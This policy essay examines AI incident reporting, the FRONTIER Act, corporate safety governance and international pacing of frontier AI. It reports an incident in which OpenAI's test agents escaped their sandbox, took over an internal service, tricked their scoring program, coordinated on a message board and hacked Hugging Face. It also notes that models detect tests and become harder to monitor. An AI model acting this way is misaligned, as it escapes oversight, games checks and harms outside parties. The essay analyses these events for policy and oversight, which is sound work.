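The coalition also wants the response to be uniform, and the state laws already allow much of that. Each lets a developer meet the state's reporting rule by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require copies of the reports, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and Illinois would also expect the federal law to require equivalent audits. A developer could then have one main deadline and one form without Congress displacing any state law. The FRONTIER Act would nonetheless displace the states' reporting duties.

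### The Hugging Face case against the clock

Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. KQED reported that Hugging Face's July 16 announcement already compared the attack to the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. According to Connecticut Daily Intel's description of the Republican attorneys general's August letter, Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized the agents were its own.

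None of this would have started a reporting deadline, because each deadline depends on what the developer knows about its own model. Hugging Face had no duty to report under these laws, though all of them allow members of the public to file reports. For the July intrusion, the earliest plausible start of the reporting period is July 19, when an alert led OpenAI's staff to their own agents. A 72-hour deadline would then have fallen on July 22, and a 15-day deadline on August 3. OpenAI told the public on July 21, before both dates.

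It probably had no legal deadline. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and California's loss-of-control category did not apply because nobody had died or been injured. Jonathan Snow, of the California governor's emergency services office, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law as a state senator, thinks it should have covered such a hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

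LawAI, a legal research institute, is less certain than Snow and finds it "far from clear" whether the breach would trigger a report under any of the three state laws. The best argument that it would relies on the category on deception, because the agents were trying to trick the program that scored their test. The exception for tests that provoke deception might not apply, since OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. But a scoring program is not obviously one of a developer's "controls or monitoring", and OpenAI could dispute that the trick showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

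The FRONTIER Act would have made the most difference before July 19. It gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred, so a company could not gain time by failing to draw the obvious conclusion. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. If that was a loss of control, the company would have had to report it within three days, about six weeks before the intrusion. The June 27 alarm would have required a report by June 30. On July 4 OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, which would have required a report by July 7. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests that day, and an agent found Hugging Face's credentials three days later.

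So of these rules, only the FRONTIER Act's could have revealed the May activity, and even that is uncertain. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that agents leaving each other messages during a test were misbehaving inside its own systems. That would be harder to argue about agents on the open internet. The OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July outage also did not know what colleagues had seen in May. Courts often treat what employees know as known to their company, but the sponsors would avoid a lawsuit over this by writing it into the bill. The rule would also have applied only if the models involved exceeded the bill's computation threshold.

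An early report might have helped, even though it would have gone to the under secretary in confidence. An office that had received OpenAI's report by July 7 and then read Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 might well have called OpenAI the same day, three days before the company's own alert. This seems to me a better argument for government-led response than the argument that the industry would learn from public findings.

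By contrast, the German wiki incident would presumably count as a loss of control under the bill, because it involved thousands of agents on an outside website. OpenAI would have had to tell the under secretary within 72 hours of learning about it, but the public would still have found out only when Reuters reported it.

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves out

The FRONTIER Act does not provide for the government to investigate past incidents and publish its findings. The summary from Lori Trahan's office lists incident reports, audits, private verification and emergency orders, but no such investigation. The under secretary would have to review each developer's incident report, but would have no deadline and no duty to find the cause. Starting by January 1, 2028, Congress and the president would receive an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents.

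Anonymity works poorly when there are roughly five frontier developers, because a description of an incident detailed enough to be useful to an engineer would probably identify the company.

According to a summary of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, if the under secretary ordered an extra assessment from a private verifier after an incident, the verifier's report would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. The published version of a developer's annual audit would cover whether the developer had followed its own plan for handling critical safety incidents, but it may come out many months after an escape and need not explain what caused the escape.

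State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and the developers' regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. This would help the letter's signatories, who could learn within days about incidents that they now read about in the news. The bill's reporting section does not specify whether they could publish what they receive. If dozens of offices each opened their own inquiry into the same report, the response would be far from uniform.

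An independent board could investigate incidents instead of the under secretary, who would have a conflict of interest. The under secretary would license the verifiers and set the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. If a model escaped after a licensed verifier had approved its safeguards, the under secretary would be investigating a failure of their own system. Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department to avoid this kind of conflict.

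### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

An investigation can also proceed under laws that predate frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection and antitrust law, began looking into AI developers in the summer of 2026. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports from the end of September that the inquiry was likely to escalate. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

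The inquiry shows that the government can already compel evidence, a power the Cyber Safety Review Board never had. If the FTC concludes that a company broke the law, it can sue or negotiate an order that binds the company for years. Anthropic has acknowledged that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

But the FTC has to determine whether a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, which is a different question from why its agents escaped. A developer that advertised safeguards but left them off may have deceived its customers. The FTC would have a harder case against a developer that promised nothing and ran a careless internal test, particularly if the victim was another company. The operator of the German wiki was not OpenAI's customer.

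The larger weakness is that the FTC generally keeps the material it compels confidential and can close an investigation without publishing an account of what happened. If it sues, the public will see its allegations. It can also publish general studies of an industry, with trade secrets removed. A study of AI incidents would be quite close to what the attorneys general want, but the FTC is not required to write one.

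Besides the FTC, Alabama and California have also sought information from OpenAI. Alabama issued a subpoena in August. California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, as Duball reports, then sued in November. OpenAI's lawyers may therefore be preparing overlapping sets of documents for several governments, none of which has to publish a full account of the July intrusion. A trial in California could make much of the evidence public, but the case might settle first.

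### Attackers, trade secrets and fear of prosecution

Critics can argue that making findings public helps attackers. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown security flaws in July, and publishing those flaws before anyone had fixed them would have helped other intruders. California's legislators gave a similar reason for keeping incident reports confidential, finding that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

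That is a good reason to delay publication, but a much weaker reason for permanent secrecy. Security researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. An AI board could do the same and leave out any technique that remained dangerous after the repair. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act do not provide for a fuller account, even after the danger has passed.

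Sharing the findings of an investigation would usually reveal few trade secrets. Other developers would mainly want to know how the agents got out, which alarms sounded and who decided to continue, and none of that shows how to build a better model. Incidents that began in training are an exception, because explaining why a model learned to cheat may require describing methods that a rival would like to copy. An investigator could see those details without publishing them. OpenAI described much of its own training in August, so a company can evidently explain such a failure without revealing its most valuable secrets.

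I think the most serious objection is that companies will report less if their reports lead to prosecution. Under the FRONTIER Act, an attorney general who opts in would receive a developer's confidential report and could also sue for violations of the reporting rules. The bill's reporting section doesn't stop that attorney general from using the report to build a separate consumer-protection case. A careful lawyer would advise the developer to interpret "loss of control" narrowly, and might advise the engineers to write less down.

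Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but the protection does not extend to crimes or accidents. Congress could adapt this system for AI by barring regulators from using a developer's prompt and honest incident report as evidence against it. Regulators could still prove the same facts from other records, and a developer that hid an incident would get no protection.

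Penalties would have to make hiding an incident worse for a developer than reporting it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report. Illinois and New York can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins. Neither fine would matter much to OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation, so a developer that hid an incident for 60 days could be fined up to $60 million, but only if someone discovered it.

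Read literally, the bill could also require too many reports, including one whenever an agent in a test opened a file it was not supposed to open. An office that received thousands of these might overlook an important one. OpenAI's proposal for California is too narrow. It would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but probably not the July 4 takeover of OpenAI's own service, which was the last good opportunity to prevent the break-in. A better definition would cover any agent that leaves the developer's systems without permission or takes administrative control of part of them.

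## Safety decisions free of the profit motive

In their third principle, the attorneys general ask for safety infrastructure and for experienced leaders who can make critical safety decisions "unburdened by profit maximization". OpenAI's staff made several such decisions before the Hugging Face intrusion, including whether to monitor the test, whether an alarm justified stopping it and when to resume. Two of the letter's signatories, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, secured conditions from OpenAI in 2025 that come close to what the principle describes. Those conditions are the best evidence of what the principle would mean in practice, though the events of 2026 suggest that wording them well is not enough.

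### Inside the companies or outside them

The official summaries do not specify who would employ these leaders. Connecticut Daily Intel, working from the letter, describes a call for safety leadership insulated from profit pressures, which could mean a company's head of safety or a federal official. "Safety infrastructure" could also mean either a developer's monitoring software and isolated test computers or a public laboratory.

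The phrase fits people inside companies better than federal officials, who have no profits to maximize. Under the first principle, experts would already lead federal oversight, so the third would add little if it meant only that. A law could still give some decisions to a public body and change who makes the rest inside each company.

The word "maximization" also matters, because a leader who does not have to maximize profit may still care whether the company survives. Delaware and California obtained a stricter rule, which bars considering shareholders' money at all.

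### What directors owe to shareholders

Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, requires directors to make informed decisions and to act loyally toward the corporation and its shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court held that the directors of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, could not openly set aside their shareholders' financial interests. But judges rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors make in good faith and without a personal stake. Google's parent company could delay a model for two months on safety grounds with little risk of losing a lawsuit, since a dangerous product can cost shareholders more than a late one.

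The law therefore allows directors to be careful but seldom requires it. The pressure comes from the chain of command. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive usually decides who runs safety, what that person earns and whether to take their advice. Suppose the head of safety wants eight more weeks of testing and a rival will release a similar model in four. The chief executive can overrule the request and later replace the head of safety or shrink their team. The head of safety knows this beforehand, so nobody has to make a threat.

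Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. This gives cautious directors more legal protection, but directors can also strike the balance in shareholders' favor. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, so a hospital shut down by an escaped AI agent could not sue on this ground. The shareholders who sue must generally together hold at least 2 percent of the stock, or $2 million worth in a listed company.

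### Four duties that would follow

If Congress wanted to free safety decisions from this pressure, it could impose four duties on frontier developers:

- *A named officer.* One senior person would answer for critical safety decisions, so that responsibility would not get lost between teams.
- *A board committee with power to stop things.* The chief executive could not overrule it. After July, its power would have to cover training runs and internal tests as well as releases.
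- *Protected tenure and budget.* The company could dismiss the officer only for good cause and with the committee's consent, and could not cut the safety budget to punish an unwelcome answer.
- *Pay unconnected to launches.* The officer would receive no bonus for a release and would hold little or no company stock. This would be the hardest duty to impose, because stock makes up much of what senior people at these companies earn.

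Regulators already impose similar requirements elsewhere. The Federal Reserve requires large bank holding companies to have a risk committee with an independent chair. The chief risk officer must report to both that committee and the chief executive, and the officer's pay must be consistent with an objective view of the risks. European privacy law forbids a company to dismiss its data protection officer for doing the job. But Silicon Valley Bank went about eight months in 2022 without a chief risk officer and failed the following March, so someone also has to check that the post is filled.

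### The Delaware and California conditions

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later built a business under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 it planned to end that control. Jennings and Bonta, whose offices supervise charities, reviewed the plan, and OpenAI changed it. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to the new version, on conditions that the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists:

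- The nonprofit appoints the business's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
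- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. The chair may attend every meeting of the business's board and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the nonprofit's board.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains much the same terms and adds ways to enforce them. OpenAI's two entities must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security, and must send California a copy. The business must supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the business's mission.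 A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

These conditions go further than the letter in one respect, because they bar any consideration of shareholders' returns in safety decisions. They also provide for the committee. They are weaker on the other duties. The listed terms do not limit the pay of OpenAI's safety staff or protect them from dismissal, and the chair is a part-time director, not an officer who runs safety day to day.

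The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. It also has a financial interest in the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, values the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion. The nonprofit might reasonably want the next launch to go well because a more valuable stake would leave it more money to give away.

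### OpenAI's first year under the conditions

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. OpenAI has not said which models these were or what worried the committee, so the delays may have been important or routine.

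The July intrusion is less reassuring because Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. It also found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff to oversee the business. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director on the nonprofit's board who was not also on the company's, and the deadline for having a second was about a month away. Two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

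More independent directors might not have helped in July. Kolter was entitled to the same information as the business's directors, but even the leaders who handled the July outage had not heard about the agents' message board. The staff who let the hacking test continue after the June alarm probably did not think their decision needed a board committee's approval. An approval right works only when the people closest to a problem recognize it and report it, so the infrastructure in the third principle is as important as the leaders. A rule that certain alarms go straight to the committee would have been more useful in June than another independent director.

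OpenAI's release of its Astra model in the fall is a better test of whether money influenced a decision. Not For Private Gain reports a rumor that a new technique made the model smarter and more cost-efficient but harder to monitor. In a September 9 letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had deployed a model it acknowledged would be harder to monitor, only weeks after its agents had evaded its safeguards. OpenAI may have a good answer, such as other protections that made up for the reduced monitoring. But if the directors accepted that reduction because the model was cheaper to run, they broke the mission-only rule. An outsider cannot tell which happened without knowing what the committee saw and decided.

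OpenAI also has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so the rule's scope is uncertain. Its first annual report on its mission, which the California agreement requires, would be an obvious place to explain this. OpenAI could also state there whether the committee's rights would survive an initial public offering, which it reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

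In 2023 Anthropic announced an independent check on its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, and the Trust was designed so that this number would grow to a majority. Anthropic must also notify the trustees before certain major corporate actions.

Anthropic's trustees have no power to halt a release. They can only choose directors who might, so the trust would act much more slowly than OpenAI's committee in an emergency. But the trustees are separate from the directors they choose, while OpenAI's two boards have nearly the same members. The trust is also easier to undo. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent, whereas OpenAI needs California's agreement to end its memorandum.

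Anthropic also has a named officer. In 2024 it made its co-founder Jared Kaplan responsible for its policy on the risks of more capable models. Kaplan has the experience the attorneys general ask for, but a co-founder's fortune depends heavily on the company's success. The same problem would arise almost anywhere, because the people who know most about frontier models tend to own part of a company that builds them. A law could let such people advise but give the power to stop a release to directors who own no part of the company.

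Both arrangements exist because a company chose an unusual structure or needed a state's consent to change one. Google and Meta are ordinary for-profit companies, and neither has announced an outside body with comparable power over its models. A federal duty would change those two companies the most.

### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026, and confirmed the dismissals on October 9. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), the company accused the three of a "breach of trust" and wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

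The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the July intrusion for OpenAI. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that what OpenAI had said about the case had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they sent the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others.

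Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help an investigator, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have embarrassed it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Protected tenure would have been useful whichever account is right, because OpenAI, which METR had investigated, would not have been the only judge of whether its own staff had told METR too much. If the researchers shared something they shouldn't have, OpenAI could have shown the evidence to its safety committee and dismissed them with more credibility. If they didn't, they might still have their jobs.

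The existing conditions may even have applied. If punishing safety researchers over their contact with an investigator is a "safety and security issue", OpenAI's directors could consider only the mission when dealing with it, but if it is an ordinary personnel matter, management could decide as it liked. The conditions do not define "safety and security issue", and a company will usually prefer to treat the punishment as a personnel matter.

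However, the principle's wording would have protected the three only if they counted as "experienced leaders". Even a safety chief whom nobody can fire depends on junior staff, whom management can fire, to report what went wrong. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, Constantin (2026) reports that at the end of October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on models until independent oversight existed.

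### Protecting people who report

A whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing employees who report wrongdoing to someone the law names, such as a regulator. Many of these laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, so they may not protect an AI employee who reports a reckless but legal test. Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

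California's SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even when the conduct they report is lawful. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority to act. It probably wouldn't cover a conversation with METR, even if Korbak's account is entirely accurate.

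When Letitia James pointed AI workers to her New York whistleblower portal in September, she said that AI's promise is "no excuse for using this technology to break the law", Connecticut Daily Intel reported. New York's labor law also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so a worker there does not always have to prove a crime. An engineer in San Francisco would mostly have to rely on California's protections. The portal's main value may be the information it collects. An OpenAI employee who saw the message board in May could have told New York about it two months before the intrusion, even though no state law clearly required the company to report it at that time.

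In Congress, the closest match is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in the Senate in May 2025. Jay Obernolte, later the main sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu led the House version. The bill would protect workers who tell regulators, Congress or their superiors that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, whether or not the company broke a law. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, later go to court, and win reinstatement and double back pay. Workers could not waive these rights by contract. Like California's law, the bill would do little for a researcher who spoke only to a private evaluator. Congress could fix that by also protecting disclosures to any investigator the developer had engaged.

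The issue has support in both parties, including from the Republican attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August, but it is rarely anyone's first priority. A September 16 coalition letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), says whistleblower protections deserve attention but leaves them out of its minimum demands.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would let employees, like any member of the public, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the new under secretary of commerce, who would have to restrict access to the report. The under secretary would have to review submissions from developers, but reviewing those from the public would be optional. Confidentiality would also protect an employee poorly when only a few people knew about the incident, since the company could guess who reported it.

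### Paper independence, investors and excessive caution

OpenAI's history is the best reason to doubt that formal independence works. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which had no duty to investors, dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors responsible for the dismissal left the board. The episode showed that a board's legal power has little effect if the staff can leave for a competitor, although the dispute was not about a particular model's safety.

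A federal law would weaken that threat. Employees could still resign over a safety committee's decision, but every other large American developer would have a similar committee. This is a stronger argument for a national rule than any in the official summaries of the third principle, because no single company can fix the problem by improving its own charter.

The OpenAI conditions largely answer another possible objection, that directors cannot serve shareholders and ignore them at the same time. Delaware law lets a company's charter change what its directors must consider, and Congress could impose the same rule on companies that would never adopt it themselves. Shareholders' interests also do not always favor speed. After an ice cream maker's products caused a deadly listeria outbreak, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the company's directors for making no effort to monitor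 food safety (*Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). A frontier developer's board that never asked about escaped agents might face a similar suit.

The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. A developer that wants customers already has a reason to be careful, since few businesses would hand their accounts to an agent known for breaking into servers. And a committee that takes the blame for every accident but gets no credit for a useful product will tend to refuse too much. It could hold back a model that finds security flaws before criminals do.

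Customers, though, reward the safety they can see. They notice when an agent deletes their files, but not when its developer can no longer monitor it properly, and they may prefer the poorly monitored agent if it costs less. The risk of excessive caution is a good reason to keep the committee's power narrow. The letter asks for independence only in "critical" safety decisions, which leaves most product decisions with management. A law could also require the committee to explain its decisions in writing, including how it weighed the harm from delay.

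### What the pending bills would require

The FRONTIER Act addresses company governance in three places. A large frontier developer's published framework must describe its internal governance practices. An outside auditor must assess how the company designates and empowers the senior people who carry out the framework. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the company's governance is adequate and recommend corrections.

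These provisions come fairly close to requiring a named officer, but they don't require that person to be free of commercial pressure. A chief executive with billions of dollars in stock could fill the role. The provisions also depend on what the company chooses to write down, which has already caused problems in California. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI published a separate framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. That framework is weaker than OpenAI's older internal policy and doesn't assign key safety judgments to an internal advisory group, as the older policy does. Since California can penalize a company for breaking its compliance framework, the company has a reason to promise less in it.

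The under secretary could prevent this through the minimum requirements for frameworks, which must cover governance and could require a committee with power to halt a release. Developers might well argue in court that such a specific requirement goes beyond what Congress authorized, so it would be safer for the sponsors to write it into the bill, using California's memorandum as a model. The sponsors could require the few companies in the top tier to have an independent committee with its own staff, authority over internal tests, and a veto over the dismissal of the head of safety.

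The bills do more to satisfy the other reading of the principle, that the decision-maker should work for the government. Federal officials, who would earn no bonus from a launch, would control the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing program and the Lieu–Moran shutdown power. But they would usually learn of a danger only after someone inside the company had recognized it and felt free to report it.

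## International cooperation on the pace of AI, and competition law

An independent safety committee can delay its own company's model, but it can't stop a rival from releasing a similar one. The fourth principle addresses this problem between companies and between countries. The Illinois Attorney General summarises it as a call for international cooperation "to pace AI advancement and prevent the development of harmful superintelligence".

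By September 2026 some of the industry's leaders wanted much the same thing. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) names Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who agreed that AI development needs to slow down. It is much harder to agree on how to measure the pace of development, who checks it and what happens to a country that cheats. If American companies settle these questions among themselves, they may break antitrust law, which the attorneys general who signed the letter help to enforce.

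### Pacing, pausing and banning

Pacing AI means controlling how fast the most capable models improve while work on them continues. A pause stops that work for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. A ban forbids a kind of system altogether. A limit on deployment keeps a model from customers but lets its developer continue training better ones.

The table shows how much these policies differ in the length of task that a model can complete, as METR measures it. It starts at 27 hours and extends METR's trend, a doubling about every 3.6 months, for one year, on the simplifying assumption that companies' internal and public models can complete tasks of the same length at the start.

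| Policy in force for a year | Best model inside the companies | Best model that customers can use |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | About 270 hours | About 270 hours |
| Pacing at half the current speed | About 86 hours | About 86 hours |
| Pause | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Limit on deployment alone | About 270 hours | 27 hours |

A ban on superintelligence would not change any of these figures until a model came close to the banned level. A limit on deployment alone would do little to prevent accidents like the one in July, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

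The attorneys general combine two of these policies. They want to *pace* AI in general and *prevent* harmful superintelligence. The word "harmful" leaves open whether they would accept any superintelligence at all. One signatory may think every system far more capable than people is dangerous, while another might welcome one that reliably did what people wanted.

A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, is clearer on this point. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people endorsed its call to prohibit the development of any superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to build, whereas the fourth principle doesn't assign it to anyone. The burden matters because it may be impossible to show that a superintelligence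 is harmful until it exists.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement, is the closest match to the first half of the principle. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. They wanted society to have "the option to buy time", according to the statement as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

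### The insiders whom the letter quotes

According to Connecticut Daily Intel, the attorneys general quote three people who build or study frontier models to support their case. The first, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in his September 6 essay *An Alien Mind* that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety".

The quotation is fair. In the next sentences, Pachocki proposes turning the companies' own safety commitments into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. The essay concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

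But the essay also gives reasons to keep training much smarter models quickly, and Pachocki considers the need for defenses against dangerous AI the strongest of them. OpenAI is also directing its research toward AI that develops better AI, because Pachocki sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki is therefore helping to speed up the field despite thinking that it should perhaps slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem a prisoner's dilemma in its headline. If one company slows down alone, it loses customers and staff while the danger from its rivals remains, so each company keeps going even if all would prefer that everyone slowed.

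Pachocki also gives a reason to prefer pacing to a complete halt. Two of the main safety techniques, training models on human feedback and reading their written reasoning for signs of misconduct, came out of general progress in AI, so a halt might hold up safety research too. But OpenAI's tests indicate that reading models' reasoning is becoming less reliable as models improve, so failing to slow down can also set back safety research.

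In the Michigan release that The Alpena News published, Amodei uses the phrase "will require government support" to explain why the United States should lead international coordination of AI development. The release doesn't include the phrase's source. Amodei was making the case widely that month, including to CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), where the pace of progress was a "warning sign". PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes a statement in which Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if researchers used it to advance alignment.

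However, Yenişafak English's *Anthropic calls for global coordination to pause frontier AI* (2026) reports that, as of June, Anthropic would back a pause only if other leading developers joined and someone could verify compliance. The attorneys general can therefore cite Amodei in support of cooperation, but not in support of an American slowdown that nobody else joins.

The third insider is Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. In September he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Connecticut Daily Intel, which reported this, doesn't name the original publication. Its paraphrase of the estimate is also ambiguous. "Could" might mean only that AI will have the ability to kill everyone, but most readers will take the figure as the chance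 that it does.

### What a 10 percent estimate can establish

A 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year. No regulator would certify an airliner with odds of crashing close to that. But engineers estimate an airliner's risk from millions of flights and from tests of its parts, and no such record exists for human extinction. Hubinger's figure expresses a degree of belief. It implies that humanity will probably survive, so even surviving the next ten years may not show whether the figure was reasonable.

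The figure does show that a senior researcher with inside knowledge takes the danger seriously. Hubinger's employer sells the technology, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as hostility to AI. A cynic might reply that frightening forecasts advertise how powerful a company's products are. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) anticipated that accusation when Amodei proposed strict rules in June. But Hubinger's admission that there is no plan does not fit that explanation well. The admission is also more useful to Congress than the percentage, because others in the field can check it by publishing a plan if they have one.

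Other researchers share Hubinger's concern. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That variation is a reason for caution, as is the fact that publishing a paper on machine learning doesn't make someone good at forecasting.

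Such an estimate also can't show that pacing would help. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and a slowdown would cut it to 8. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 160 million lives in expectation and justify enormous sacrifices. But if the slowdown let a more reckless developer take the lead, the risk might rise to 12 percent. The argument for the fourth principle depends on how a slowdown would change the risk, which Hubinger's number doesn't measure. Amodei's claim about an extra year or two is the relevant one, and it is a judgment about how quickly alignment research can progress.

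Someone who finds these numbers too speculative can still support pacing for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI did not know for a week that its own agents were attacking another company. If models improve faster than their developers can learn to supervise them, such accidents will get worse, and a slower pace would help even if there were no risk of extinction.

### A measure, a limit, verification and a consequence

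Pacing AI, like enforcing a speed limit, requires a way to measure speed, a stated limit, somebody who checks, and a penalty. Each of these would require action from developers and governments.

- *A measure.* Developers would have to report how capable their models are, including models still in training, on a scale that means the same for everyone.
- *A limit.* Governments, or the developers themselves, would have to agree how far models may advance and what lets a developer go further.
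- *Verification.* Developers would have to admit inspectors and keep records of their training. Governments would have to let foreigners or an international body check companies on their soil.
- *A consequence.* A violator would have to lose something worth more than the advantage gained by cheating, such as access to chips or to foreign customers.

The consequence may be the easiest of these to design. In July Altman proposed an American-led forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the forum would certify countries and companies, and would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a body closer to FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Its reviews before release would be voluntary at first, but companies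 might later have to pass them to sell in the market.

The hardest part is choosing what to measure. The FRONTIER Act relies on the amount of computation used in training, which misses models that achieve more with less computation. Tests of ability quickly become outdated, and models can often detect when they are being tested.

### OpenAI's proposal and the trouble with perplexity

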